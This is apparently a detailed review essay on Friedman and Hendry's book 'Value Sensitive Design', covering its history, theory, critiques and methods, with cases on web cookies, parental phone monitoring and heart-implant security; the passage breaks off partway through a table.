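# Friedman and Hendry's "Value Sensitive Design: Shaping Technology with Moral Imagination" (2019)

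## The book, its authors and the origins of the approach

Value sensitive design is a principled, systematic approach to accounting for human values throughout the design of technology. It developed in computing in the 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to heart implants, wastewater treatment and wind farms. In *Value Sensitive Design: Shaping Technology with Moral Imagination* (MIT Press, May 2019), Friedman and Hendry bring together the approach's theory, its methods and a set of applications.

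Friedman and Hendry hold that all technologies reflect human values to some degree and affect them in return (p. 1). They define human values as what people find important in life, with an emphasis on ethical and moral matters (p. 4). If they are right, a design team that never discusses values will still build some into its technology without choosing them. Engineers usually judge a system by whether it is reliable, efficient and correct. Friedman and Hendry want to add human values to those criteria, so that people could call a system poor, and its designers negligent, for neglecting them (p. 56).

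Many engineers find that daunting. The Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026) quotes an interview in which Friedman says people usually reply that they are technical, are not moral philosophers and have little time. Her answer was a toolkit that engineers could learn quickly and that would lead to better, if not perfect, systems.

A solar project in Finland illustrates value sensitive design. Mok and Hyysalo asked whether solar arrays could go on the roof of the Dipoli, a heritage building at Aalto University with a distinctive silhouette (pp. 5–6). They began with a conceptual investigation of what was at stake, and identified cultural heritage, the prestige of the campus, ecological modernisation and cost. For the empirical investigation, they reviewed the architecture and interviewed architects. Then, in a technical investigation, they put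 prototype arrays on the roof and compared their appearance with their expected output. The angle of an array affects both, so they had to consider the two together. The project ended with the idea of "subtle visibility", a balance between preserving the roofscape and producing substantial energy.

### Stakeholders and technology

Designers in the 1990s spoke mostly of "users", a word that leaves out people who are affected by a system but do not use it. Friedman and Hendry speak of stakeholders instead (p. 36). Direct stakeholders interact with the technology, while indirect stakeholders rarely or never do but are still affected by it. Their clearest example is a medical record system whose direct stakeholders are doctors, nurses and insurance companies (p. 38). Patients may never touch the system, but they are indirect stakeholders because they suffer if the record omits an allergy or a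 diagnosis leaks. Society at large might also be an indirect stakeholder, since record systems can change the economics of health care (p. 39).

These labels describe roles, so the same person can be a direct stakeholder in one situation and an indirect one in another. A police officer on duty in a patrol car with a video camera is a direct stakeholder in the camera system, but she is an indirect one if a colleague's car films her on an evening walk (p. 39). Common indirect roles include the bystander, such as a bus passenger who has to listen to a stranger's intimate phone call, and the "human data point", a person whom a system records but who cannot access the record directly (pp. 39–40). The patient in the medical example is a human data point, as is a driver whose licence plate a street camera reads.

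The category includes institutions, future generations, other species, and even historic buildings and sacred mountaintops (p. 37). To keep it within limits, a team should be able to explain why it includes one group and sets another aside. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that no procedure guarantees a complete list of stakeholders, and that they have no principled rule for when an indirect stakeholder's interests should outweigh a direct stakeholder's (pp. 43–44). The concept brings patients into the discussion of the record system, but it does not settle what to do if they want less data shared and the insurers want more.

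Friedman and Hendry define technology equally broadly. They begin with simple, human-scale tools such as a stone axe or a paring knife, from which tractors and nuclear power plants differ at most in degree. They add infrastructure, meaning the roads, buildings, energy sources and organisations that a society needs to run. They also include policy, arguing that law and regulation shape human activity too (p. 20). Their argument for including policy takes only a few lines, and they present it as their current view, not a settled one.

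Counting rules among the things a team designs has a practical use, because the team can then answer a problem with a rule. One group of developers wanted to release the code for a location-aware mobile device as open source without losing its privacy protections. Lawyers revised the open-source licence to include specific privacy commitments, which bound other developers who adapted the code (p. 51). A privacy feature in the software would not have had the same effect, because the next programmer could have removed it.

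In principle, the approach is not tied to any particular technology, but nearly all the early projects dealt with information systems. Friedman and Hendry leave open how much the theory and methods will need to change for other kinds of technology (p. 21).

### The authors and the history of the approach

Batya Friedman came to the subject through computing and education, starting in her early twenties with work in computer teaching at the Lawrence Hall of Science in Berkeley (p. 11). She then trained at the University of California, Berkeley, with Elliot Turiel, a psychologist whose work distinguishes moral judgements from matters of convention and personal choice. David Hendry trained at Guelph, Cambridge and Aberdeen (p. xx). According to his profile at the University of Washington Information School, he teaches human-computer interaction, information system design and the foundations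 of information science. Friedman, now professor emerita at the school, and Hendry, an associate professor, direct the Value Sensitive Design Lab together, according to the author note in Schweitzer Online's *Value Sensitive Design, second edition*.

The approach predates Friedman and Hendry's work on it together. They date it to the 1990s and trace its roots to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Peter Kahn (p. xv). Friedman and Kahn gave a conceptual analysis of agency in humans and machines, what agency implies for moral action, and what designers should consider in a system's technical features. They ended by calling for empirical work on people's moral psychology. The approach's three kinds of investigation (conceptual, technical and empirical) were therefore already there in outline, though nobody had yet combined them in a project.

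Friedman introduced the name in "Value-Sensitive Design", a 1996 article for the magazine *Interactions*. She had not yet moved to Washington. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *User Autonomy*, a workshop paper on how much control people should have over their computers, give her address as Colby College in Maine. A year later, CSLI Publications published *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, a collection of essays that she edited. The approach is still motivated by the complaint in the publisher's description that designers work to make machines run reliably, efficiently and correctly but rarely focus on human values.

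In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined Alan Borning, a computer scientist, at the University of Washington, and the three founded the Value Sensitive Design Lab with support from the Information School and the departments of psychology and computer science (p. xvi). In May of that year Friedman had organised a five-person workshop in Washington, DC, to set a research agenda. A second workshop, in Seattle in September 2000, drew nearly thirty people from fields as different as philosophy and computer security. The US National Science Foundation funded both. Hendry's publications on the approach came later and include a 2012 paper with Friedman on the Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts for designers, which the lab's *Publications* page recommends to beginners.

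Around 2000 the researchers decided not to specialise in any one value, technology or population (p. 8), which explains much of the book's breadth. They wanted to try the approach in many settings so that its blind spots would show. They also chose to argue by building things, so that anyone who thought such design could not be done would have to reckon with working artefacts as well as papers (pp. 9–10). Working artefacts are good evidence that such design is possible, but weaker evidence that another method would not have done as well, because an artefact on its own offers no comparison.

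Several summaries came before the book: a handbook chapter in 2003, an encyclopedia entry in 2004, a chapter with three case studies in 2006, and then a survey of methods. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), in *Value Sensitive Design*, a draft with the same main title as the book, define the approach as accounting for values in a "principled and comprehensive" manner. By 2017, "systematic" had replaced "comprehensive" in the definition. The newer wording is easier to satisfy, since a team can follow a system without having to prove that it thought of every value.

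Chapter 3, a large part of the book, is an expanded version of *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (2017), in which Friedman, Hendry and Borning describe 14 methods. They looked for methods that researchers had invented or heavily adapted to study values in technology, and that could more or less stand alone. They also wanted a broad range of values and applications, and preferred methods already used in several projects. The chapter adds three methods. Stakeholder tokens are small human-like figures that people label and arrange on paper to map who is involved. The multi-lifespan timeline and multi-lifespan co-design get participants to think beyond a single generation.

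### Four earlier research communities

Value sensitive design emerged as personal computers, commercial internet services and the World Wide Web brought computing out of elite universities and large companies and into ordinary homes (p. 11). By the mid to late 1980s, four research communities were already working on computing and human values, and Friedman and Hendry explain their own approach by describing what each offered and lacked (pp. 12–14).

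Computer ethics was mostly the work of applied moral philosophers. They used existing moral theory to clarify problems and sometimes to prescribe conduct, and they asked how computing might stretch older concepts such as privacy. Social informatics, which did not yet go by that name, belonged to social scientists who studied systems already in use. In one case, a newspaper brought in a computer system that let editors open reporters' files without asking. When the reporters found out, some regained their privacy by keeping their drafts in files with obscure names (p. 46). This research showed that people resist technology as well as adapt to it. But Friedman and Hendry believe that neither the philosophers nor the social scientists gave much guidance to engineers building a system.

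The other two communities, computer-supported cooperative work and participatory design, did build systems. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work designed technology to help people collaborate, at first mainly small groups of computer professionals. They attended to values that matter when people work in groups, such as cooperation, privacy, ownership and trust. Participatory design came largely from Scandinavia, where unions were strong and co-determination laws gave employees a say in how firms were run. Its practitioners were firmly committed to workplace democracy and used workers' own knowledge to design the systems those workers would use. Friedman and Hendry criticize both communities for staying close to the workplace in the 1990s, when computers were spreading well beyond it.

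Value sensitive design was not the first attempt to bring values into design, since participatory design already had political values at its core. Friedman and Hendry claim that the new approach was broader, covering any human value, any type of technology and any context of use. Theirs is a founder's history, and it describes the four communities as they stood about thirty years ago. They acknowledge that participatory design has developed vigorously since then (p. 16) and say that their own projects have borrowed its Future Workshops method (p. 60).

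The name reflects the same wish to work alongside others. "User-centered" and "human-centered" design were popular labels at the time. The researchers considered "value-centered" and "value-based" design but rejected them because they seemed to imply that values would dominate every other consideration in the technical work (p. 14). "Sensitive" implies only that designers should bring values forward while they continue to use technical methods that already work well. The hyphen used in 1996 was soon dropped, and the capital letters were dropped once people outside the original group had taken up the approach and it no longer looked like a brand.

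### How the book is built

The book has five chapters: an introduction, theory, method, applications and a conclusion. Chapter 2 sets out nine theoretical commitments: tools and technology, human values, the interactional stance (people shape technologies, which shape people and societies), the three kinds of investigation, stakeholders, value tensions (values that pull against each other but that a design may still balance), the co-evolution of technology and social structure, multi-lifespan design for problems that outlast a human life, and "progress, not perfection". Chapter 3 presents the 17 methods, then gives advice on combining them and inventing new ones.

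Chapter 4 consists of ten reports on fields of application, among them informed consent online, human-robot interaction, homeless young people, and land use and transport (pp. 106–107). Researchers who had worked in each field wrote the reports, which introduce the values at issue, discuss two or three projects and end with reflections. Friedman wrote two and Hendry co-wrote one. The rest come from people close to the approach. Janet Davis, Nathan Freier and Lisa Nathan, who each wrote a report alone, are former students, and Borning helped write two. Every report has at least one author who wrote the book or is thanked in its preface. The chapter is therefore a well-informed account of what practitioners did and learned, but not an outside test of the approach.

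The MIT Press published a second edition in 2026. According to the Value Sensitive Design Lab, 40% of the material is new, including five methods, three fields of application and eight hands-on studios for teaching.

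## Human values, technology and moral imagination

Friedman and Hendry base their case for designing with values on what they call the interactional stance. On this view, people shape the technologies they build, whether as individuals, organisations or societies, and those technologies then shape human experience and society (p. 29). In some strictly hierarchical organisations, for example, the hierarchy has shaped the email software, which now helps to keep that hierarchy in place. Senior staff can email anyone below them, while junior staff can email only their boss and perhaps one or two levels higher (p. 49).

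The interactional stance competes with two other views. Technological determinists think technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Social determinists think social forces decide what a technology does, so its design matters little. If either group were right, designers would have little reason to think about values. In *Values, Imagination, and Praxis*, a review of the book, Umbrello (2019) observes that the interactional stance is uncontroversial in the sociology of technology, but that technological determinism still has a strong hold in Silicon Valley.

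### What the stance implies for designers

Friedman and Hendry claim that a technology's features make it suit some activities and values more than others, which become harder to realise (p. 34), though they do not think features determine the outcome. For example, a blurred video link between offices protects privacy, while a sharp one lets colleagues see who is in and what they are doing. An electronic reader can make a text accessible to blind people as well as sighted ones, and a record system that accepts nicknames and preferred names lets people represent themselves better than one that accepts only legal names (pp. 29–30).

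Designers also lack full control over a technology's effects. Two groups with different values can use the same technology and get different results. Marketing and the choice between opt-in and opt-out rules affect how people take up a product, and some people will refuse to use it (p. 30). Use changes over time as people get training, customise the system and find workarounds. A team therefore cannot work out a system's effects from its specification alone and has to study people using it.

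Sometimes the right decision is to build nothing. Friedman and Hendry imagine a team that examines a brand of electronic voting machine and finds that it provides no reliable chain of custody for votes. The team might recommend scrapping the machines and going back to the mechanical, paper-based system (p. 30).

The interactional stance is hard to refute in its general form, because almost any case will show people and technology influencing each other to some degree. A sharper test is to change one feature of a technology and see whether people respond differently. Nathan Freier did this in a 2008 study of 8- and 9-year-olds. The children played noughts and crosses with an on-screen avatar that a person secretly operated, and Freier interviewed them about it (pp. 72, 78). When the avatar claimed rights, 90% of the children attributed moral standing to it, meaning they thought its treatment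 mattered morally. When it made no such claim, 47% did (p. 129).

A gap of 43 percentage points is good evidence that a design choice can change a moral judgement. It also matters that 47% of the children attributed moral standing to the avatar without any prompting from it. Both findings fit the interactional stance. But Freier recorded what children said, and human-robot interaction researchers still debate whether behaviour or reported thought is the better evidence (p. 130). He also suggests that design choices affect how children come to understand their relationships with technology, but the percentages alone cannot establish this.

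### What counts as a human value

Friedman's definition of human values has broadened since the 1990s. In the collection she edited in 1997, she granted that any activity reflects values of some kind, and gave her preference for tea over soda as an example. She set such personal values aside and focused mainly on human welfare and justice (p. 22).

Friedman drew on Turiel's distinction between the moral, conventional and personal domains of social judgement. People justify moral judgements by appeal to justice, fairness, rights or welfare. Conventional judgements concern shared habits that help social life run smoothly, and personal judgements concern matters that are up to the individual. The boundaries can shift with the setting. Most people in Western societies regard wearing a bathrobe as a personal choice, but many would see wearing one to a dignitary's funeral as a breach of convention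 and also a moral wrong, because it shows disrespect (p. 22). She preferred the term "human values" to "moral values" because it left room for such cases.

By 2006, Friedman and her colleagues had widened the definition to whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their examples included friendship, clean air, nice manners and morning tea (p. 23), although Friedman had set tea aside nine years earlier. The 2019 definition keeps this breadth but adds a focus on ethics and morality (p. 24). A team can use that focus to decide where to look hardest, but not what to exclude. Friedman and Hendry leave it to each project to spell out what is important and which of it is a moral matter.

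A list of values could make that work easier. In 2003 Friedman and Kahn discussed twelve values with ethical import. Nine were traditional, such as privacy, trust, autonomy and accountability, and three were less familiar in computing: identity, calmness and environmental sustainability (p. 27). The 2006 version, which Friedman and Hendry reprint with short definitions, adds courtesy, for a total of thirteen (p. 28).

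The case for a list of values is mostly practical. It gives designers a reason to discuss values in settings where nobody usually does, and saves each team from defining privacy or trust from scratch. One objection is that any list will be incomplete and will favour the people whose concerns are on it (p. 26). In 2003, for example, Friedman and Kahn wrote that including these values suggested that "they have a distinct claim on resources", which readers could take to mean that the twelve listed values outranked all others. Friedman and Hendry now explain that "they" referred to human values in general, and admit that the sentence was ambiguous (pp. 26–27).

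Friedman and Hendry compare this with a dispute between Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, two leading thinkers on the capabilities approach, which judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum favours a definite list of capabilities that every country should write into its constitution, while Sen's readers take him to hold that each group should choose its own (p. 26). Friedman and Hendry do not take a side. They offer their list of values as an aid and recommend that teams also ask stakeholders what matters to them (p. 91).

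### Does the approach need an ethical theory?

The main objection to value sensitive design arises from its practice of asking stakeholders what they value. Interviews and surveys can establish what people value, but these facts alone do not show what anyone ought to do. Friedman and her colleagues accepted this in 2006, in a passage the book reprints (p. 23). Yet design decisions are often about what ought to be done, especially when they favour one group over another. Critics conclude that designers need an ethical theory to justify their choices.

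If patients and insurers disagree about how much data a medical record system should share, a survey can establish how many people hold each view, but the designers cannot learn from it whose wishes should prevail.

Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in her 2011 paper *What Values in Design?* that value sensitive design has no method for telling genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, extend her argument to values that everyone shares. They argue that even if researchers could show that all people hold a certain value, this would not show that people should hold it, or that it should take priority over a conflicting value. Huldtgren trained at the Value Sensitive Design Lab and in 2013 co-wrote a version of one of the approach's standard accounts.

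Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer a "mid-level" ethical theory, a small set of principles for a particular field, like those that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for biomedical ethics. Each principle holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one, and users make it specific by working out when, how and to whom it applies. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on such principles. For instance, a utilitarian and a Kantian might both accept respect for autonomy as a rule for medical research. They think that the grand principles of moral philosophy, such as maximising utility, are too abstract to decide particular cases. Reasoning from case to case has a different weakness, because judging two cases to be morally alike already requires a principle that connects them.

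The objection is partly right. Data cannot justify a design without a premise about what is right, and a team that presents survey results as a moral justification is mistaken. But the premise may not have to come from a theory. A team could publicly defend a single principle, such as that nobody should lose medical care because of a software feature, without adopting a whole system of ethics. Mid-level theories also still require judgement. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people rank and balance the same principles very differently, and that it is unclear how to justify a decision when principles conflict.

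### The opposite complaint

Other critics think that value sensitive design already assumes too much about morality. Friedman and Hendry attribute this view to Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) and to Borning and Michael Muller in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012). These critics worry that the approach treats values as more universal than they are and leaves too little room for those of a particular culture, community or person (p. 24). Borning helped to found the lab, so this criticism too comes partly from within. According to Jacobs and Huldtgren, he and Muller also objected that researchers wrote in a disembodied voice, which made their own moral assumptions seem authoritative and impartial.

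The book contains some support for the complaint. The reprinted list defines privacy as an individual's claim or right to control information about himself or herself (p. 28), which might not suit a society where families or elders make such decisions. Friedman and Hendry describe their own treatment of stakeholders as "largely individualistic" and ask how it would work in hierarchical or communal societies (pp. 168–169). They take no definite position on whether universal values exist, but they say their theory nudges designers towards human well-being, dignity and justice, which they call values of a universal nature (p. 173).

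Friedman and Hendry regard their definition as an appropriate balance between the two groups of critics (p. 24). But criticism from both sides does not show that the middle position is right, because both complaints could be correct. An approach could implicitly favour individual rights and still offer no way to decide when one right should give way to another.

### The reply, and what it leaves to the designer

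Friedman and Hendry say that moral disagreement will continue and that designers cannot wait for it to end. Following the philosopher Michael Sandel, they describe Western debates about justice as centered on welfare, freedom and virtue, and add that other worldviews put harmony or community first (p. 7). They therefore let each project choose its own ethical theory. For example, Aimee van Wynsberghe used care ethics to develop criteria for robots that look after elderly people, and M. L. Cummings applied just war theory to the controls of missile systems (p. 173). Designers may start from the outlook of a particular culture, but must explain its ethical basis (p. 24).

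This is a good reason to begin work before philosophers agree. It helps less when a team must choose between two respectable theories that favour different designs. With the medical records, a designer who wants to maximise welfare might share more data because sharing improves treatment overall, while one who regards privacy as a right might refuse. The book has no rule for choosing between the theories and leaves the designer ultimately responsible for settling conflicts between values (p. 48). She could therefore pick whichever theory supports the design she already wanted.

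Project reports now often reduce this problem by including a section on the researchers' own stance, as Borning and Muller recommended (p. 173). This helps readers spot a bias but not decide whether a choice was right. Jacobs and Huldtgren also leave practitioners free to choose a theory, but want them to state their principles at the start and keep to them. This is a useful safeguard because it is harder to fit a principle to a design that does not exist yet.

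Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* describes a related Dutch approach whose aims distinguish facts from values. The approach seeks moral acceptability as well as social acceptance, so designers must examine whether stakeholders' values are themselves morally acceptable. Value sensitive design has no equally explicit step. A team could add one, but designers would still need a standard of acceptability.

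### Moral imagination

Friedman and Hendry begin by explaining the "moral imagination" in their subtitle. Technology, they write, comes from people imagining an alternative to the way things are and then acting to bring it about. Imagination can also be moral, when people picture what it would be for human beings and other creatures to live well, and what a good society would be like (p. 1). Friedman and Hendry want designers to use both kinds of imagination together.

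Friedman and Hendry say little more about moral imagination. The index lists one page for the term. In the concluding chapter, they say in a single sentence that the theory and methods bring technical and moral imagination together (p. 167). Lisa Nathan, who wrote the report on the Envisioning Cards, lists as an open question whether the cards stimulate designers' "ethical imaginations" at all (p. 164). This is a thin treatment of an idea that the Value Sensitive Design Lab calls central to the approach in *About VSD*. Friedman and Hendry do not explain how moral imagination works, how people can improve it, or how to tell when it has misled them.

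A fuller account might draw on work outside the field. Umbrello's 2019 paper, *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design: Using Moral Imagination Theory to Inform Responsible Technology Design*, uses an existing theory of moral imagination, as its subtitle indicates, whereas Friedman and Hendry introduce the term without one. They offer a set of practical exercises instead, of which the value scenario relies most directly on imagination.

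A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use. Designers had long written scenarios to work out how a user would handle a particular feature. Value scenarios also cover people who never use the technology and the effects of many people using it for a long time (p. 69). Stakeholders can write them too. In a 2011 study, Jill Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, among others, to write about how a mobile phone could help keep someone like them safe. Two of them raised points that a designer who had never lived on the street could easily have missed. A young woman wrote that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking made dangerous drivers less likely to stop. A young man doubted that phones kept people safe, because anyone who called the police about a crime might get beaten up later for "snitching" (p. 98).

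### "One Dad's Dilemma"

The book prints one scenario in full, about PhoneTracker, an imaginary app that lets parents secretly read their children's text messages and switch on the phone's microphone (p. 97). Paul is raising his 14-year-old son, Ben, alone. They are close, though Ben has become more distant since he started high school. A colleague, Betty, tells Paul that she used the app to find out about a rough party and keep her daughter away from it. She thinks any parent who does not use such a tool is negligent. Paul is appalled at first, but begins to doubt himself and installs the app without telling Ben.

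For months, everything Ben's father finds matches what Ben has told him. He also learns a lot about Ben's best friend, Jon, and wonders whether he is spying on Jon too and whether he should tell Jon's parents. Then Ben catches him looking at the website. Ben storms out, throws his phone away the next day and stops talking to his father, and their relationship never fully recovers.

Umbrello considers this one of the book's most compelling examples. The story reveals two problems that a list of the app's features would not. Betty's part, which gives the story much of its force, shows how a product could change people's idea of a good parent, so that those who would rather trust their children feel pressure to watch them. Jon's part draws attention to someone who never agreed to any monitoring.

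Still, the writer decides how a story ends. Here the monitoring turns up nothing bad about Ben and the secret comes out. Another writer could have had the app save Ben's life, and readers might have formed the opposite opinion. A scenario can show that a harm is possible, but not how common it would be or what most families want.

Jon's scenario is one of about 20 that Alexei Czeskis and colleagues, including Friedman and Borning, wrote for *Parenting from the Pocket* (2010), a study of phone technology for keeping teenagers safe (p. 96). They also interviewed nine teenagers and their parents, 18 people in all (p. 119). Participants considered a phone that senses aspects of a teenager's situation and reports them to a parent. They answered first as a family using the system, and then from Jon's position, as if a friend had the phone and the friend's parent could learn about them (pp. 120–121).

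The interviews confirmed some of what the researchers had imagined. Both generations worried about privacy, much more so when a phone reported a teenager's mood than when it reported location. Their concern also depended heavily on whether there was an emergency and whether the teenager knew about the monitoring. The last point fits the story, in which Paul's secrecy causes much of the harm.

Teenagers and their parents largely agreed on how much the teenagers should share about their daily activities, and where they differed, the teenagers tended to offer more information than the parents wanted (p. 119). The researchers had expected the teenagers to want to share less than their parents would like. If they had designed from their scenarios alone, they might have built a system around a conflict that these families did not have.

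The finding comes from only nine families, all of whom volunteered in parent-teenager pairs, so they presumably got on fairly well. Families in conflict might have answered differently. The participants were also discussing a system they had not lived with, and Paul and Ben also got on well before Ben discovered the app. The interviews are therefore good evidence against assuming that teenagers always want to share less, but only weak evidence of how families in general would behave.

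The team used the stories and the interviews to set its technical goals. One was a system that strongly protects information about a teenager in ordinary situations but in an emergency releases it immediately to the appropriate people (p. 119). The families' answers support that design, but it also depends on a moral judgement that safety should come before privacy when someone is in danger.

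## Methods and cases

### Three kinds of investigation

A value sensitive design project combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, the team works out who the stakeholders are, which values are involved and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, the team studies people, using any suitable social science method. In a technical investigation, the team examines how an existing technology supports or hinders a value, or designs a new technology to support it (pp. 32–35).

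In the conceptual part, how a team defines a value affects what it then studies. Friedman and two colleagues proposed in 2000 that people trust when they are vulnerable to harm from others but believe those others would not harm them. *Trust in Cyberspace*, a report from the same period, applied the word to systems that perform as expected, for example by being secure and reliable (pp. 32–33). A team using the report's definition could test for trust by testing the system, but under Friedman's definition it would also have to ask what users believe about the people behind the website.

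The first project to make full use of all three investigations dealt with web cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and can read later. It ran from about 1999 to 2002, and Friedman describes it in chapter 4 (pp. 107–115).

The researchers began by asking what informed consent would mean online. They adapted the Belmont Report, a 1978 US statement of principles for research on human subjects, into a model with five parts:

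- **Disclosure:** people receive accurate information about likely benefits and harms, including what data a site collects, who will see it, how long the site will keep it and why.
- **Comprehension:** they understand what the site has told them.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody coerces or manipulates them. Friedman notes that having only one reasonable way to get a necessary service can also be a form of coercion.
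- **Competence:** they have the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent, which is a particular concern on sites for children.
- **Agreement:** they have a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and perhaps to change their minds later.

The team then used the model to assess the two most common browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, in all their major versions from 1995 to 1999. Users gained options over those years, such as declining cookies or accepting only some. But throughout, both browsers accepted every cookie by default without showing it to the user (p. 110). By the model's standard, users who never opened the settings had neither been informed about cookies nor agreed to them. Millett, Friedman and Felten concluded in *Cookies and web browser design* that cookie technology had improved but that "some startling problems" remained. They described six of these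 problems and suggested remedies.

The researchers then built their own remedy, a plug-in for the Mozilla browser. A "cookie watcher" at the side of the window showed each cookie as a site set it, with a red background if the cookie came from a third party. A pop-up let users review and manage individual cookies when they chose to.

Finally, the team tested the plug-in with users. Friedman reports mostly positive results but gives no figures, so readers cannot judge how much the plug-in helped. The test also revealed two problems. Users wanted to know when and why a site used a cookie, as well as when it set one, but the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate made this difficult. They also found it a burden to give explicit consent repeatedly. The team therefore added to the model a requirement that consent must not place an undue burden on people (pp. 79, 111).

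This revision is the project's best evidence for combining the investigations. The original five parts all encourage designers to tell people more and ask them more often, and analysis alone had not led the researchers to limit this. The model still does not specify how much burden is too much, and Friedman acknowledges that good solutions "remain elusive" (p. 113).

The cookie project carried out its investigations in a fairly linear order, but other projects have started with different kinds of investigation. Work with homeless young people began with an empirical investigation, and work on the security of mobile devices began with a technical one. Some critics thought the approach had to begin with a conceptual investigation. Friedman and Hendry call this an error (p. 35). The error is understandable, since they also advise teams to do some conceptual work "relatively early" to avoid blind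 spots (p. 103).

### Trade-offs, conflicts and tensions

Investigations often reveal opposing values. Researchers in the field first called these cases design trade-offs, then value conflicts and most recently value tensions. Friedman and Hendry think the choice of term influences the solutions designers look for, and they illustrate this with privacy and security (pp. 44–45).

A designer who sees a trade-off assumes that more of one value means less of the other. Watching people closely may protect them, but it leaves them less privacy. A designer who sees a conflict accepts that the values may clash but tries to serve both, perhaps with an office network that has no wireless connection and no link to the internet, though such a network might be impractical where access also matters. A designer who sees a tension looks for a balance that keeps each value intact. A system might allow anonymity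 for some types of information and require a known source for others.

The terms "conflict" and "tension" differ only slightly, since both leave room for a design that respects both values. The advice not to assume a trade-off too early is more useful. Sometimes, though, there may be no good balance to find, as with persuasion profiling, which identifies the kind of appeal, such as to authority or popularity, that works best on a particular person. Research suggests that people resist these appeals more once they notice them, so asking for informed consent could make the technique less effective (p. 125).

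Friedman and Hendry offer two general strategies for difficult cases (pp. 47–48). The first is to seek agreement on a design without requiring agreement on the reasons for it. For example, one household might want a system that runs the dishwasher at off-peak times because it saves money, and another because it protects the environment. The second is to pause and wait for a better idea or for circumstances to change. Waiting leaves the current arrangement in place and so benefits whoever it already favours, a drawback they do not discuss.

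### The 17 methods

The table groups the book's methods by what a team would mainly use them for.

| Purpose | Methods |
|---|---|
| Identify stakeholders and the sources of values | Stakeholder analysis; stakeholder tokens; value source analysis |
| Draw out and represent people's values | Value scenario; value sketch; value-oriented semi-structured interview; scalable assessments of information dimensions; value-oriented mock-up, prototype or field deployment; value sensitive action-reflection model |
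| Analyse values and choose between options | Value-oriented coding manual; ethnographically informed inquiry; model for informed consent online; value dams and flows |
| Design rules and institutions along with technology | Co-evolution of technology and social structure |
| Think across generations | Multi-lifespan timeline; multi-lifespan co-design |
| Prompt ideas and criticism at any stage | Envisioning Cards |

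Several of the methods are simpler than their names suggest. In a value source analysis, a team separates the values a project officially supports from those of its designers and its stakeholders. The designers of UrbanSim, a computer simulation for planning land use and transport, tended to favour the environment, but the project was supposed to treat environmental and economic concerns even-handedly. They scheduled regular design reviews to make sure it did (p. 68). A scalable assessment varies one aspect of a question to see when opinions change. For instance, researchers might ask people how comfortable they would be searching public records by state, by city, by neighbourhood and then by home address (p. 72).

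Value sketches can reveal misunderstandings that people might not put into words. Researchers asked web users to draw a secure connection, which browsers at the time marked with a key or a padlock. Some users mistakenly drew a protected place on the web instead of protection for data in transit (pp. 70–71, 112). Someone who makes this mistake might trust a site with personal data merely because the connection is encrypted. The researchers later suggested an armoured car as a better symbol, but did not test it.

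The advice on interviewing is similarly practical. An older person who dislikes a home video system might say that she is willing to let her family know that she has visitors but not who they are. If the interviewer asks why, she might explain that she has a new friend who is none of their business (pp. 92–93). The second answer shows that she wants to control one particular piece of information, which a designer can address.

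The multi-lifespan methods suit slow processes such as recovery from genocide or the regrowth of old forests (p. 52). The first project of this kind, Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal, is a collection of video interviews with staff of the international court that tried people for the 1994 genocide. In related workshops, Rwandans and others from the region who were living in the United States designed information systems to support justice and healing 20 years in the future (pp. 82–84). Researchers can learn only slowly whether such designs work, and Friedman and Hendry say the work will need funding and evaluation standards suited to that timescale (p. 55).

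Friedman and Hendry recommend choosing whichever methods "make good sense" for the context, technology and values (p. 102). This leaves experienced researchers free to adapt but gives beginners little guidance. The value dams and flows method is an exception, because it has definite steps and produces a decision.

### Value dams and flows

The method begins with a survey or interviews about specific design options. Asking people to balance two values in the abstract, such as reputation and trust, has often proved less useful than asking about one feature and its effect on one value (p. 94). The team removes the "dams", which are options that more than a small share of stakeholders strongly object to. It then gives priority to the "flows", the remaining options that many people like (p. 80).

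In an example with invented numbers, a hospital asks 50 people about three possible features of a medical record system and decides to drop any feature that at least 8% of them (four people) strongly object to.

| Invented feature | People who like it | Strong objectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sharing with every clinic in the region | 35 | 6 (12%) | Removed |
| A log showing patients who has opened their record | 28 | 1 (2%) | Favoured |
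| A choice of colour schemes | 5 | 0 | Kept at low priority |

Automatic sharing would win a simple vote, but it is the only feature that the value dams and flows method rules out, because six people find it seriously objectionable. The method protects minorities whom a majority would outvote. It is also prudent, since a few determined opponents can prevent a system from working.

But the method counts objections without assessing the reasons for them. The six might fear that an abusive relative who works at a clinic will find them, or they might simply dislike change, and the feature is dropped in either case. The count also leaves out what the 35 supporters lose, which could be serious if sharing would warn an emergency doctor about an allergy. The result therefore still needs the kind of moral argument that critics say value sensitive design fails to supply.

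Friedman and Hendry report that researchers have set the threshold for removing a feature at roughly 7–10% of participants, and they call the right figure an open question (p. 80). With 50 people, the choice within that range makes little difference, since it takes either four or five objectors to remove a feature. In a small study, it can determine whether one person's objection is enough.

### Security for heart implants

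A study of patients with heart implants illustrates the problem. Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, can communicate wirelessly with a doctor's equipment. In 2008 researchers showed that someone with cheap homemade equipment could change the settings of one defibrillator model or make it deliver a large shock. They considered the risk to patients low at the time but expected it to grow as devices gained longer range.

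A password known only to the patient's doctor would make the implant more secure but could make it less safe. If the patient arrives unconscious at another hospital, staff there may need immediate access, for example to switch off a defibrillator before surgery. Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, asked patients at a Boston clinic what they thought of eight possible solutions, using rough physical mock-ups to make each one easier to imagine. They analysed interviews with 13 patients but compared the views of only 11, because they could not classify the other two patients' answers about the designs.

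| Security design | Liked (of 11) | Disliked (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet engraved with a password | 0 | 3 |
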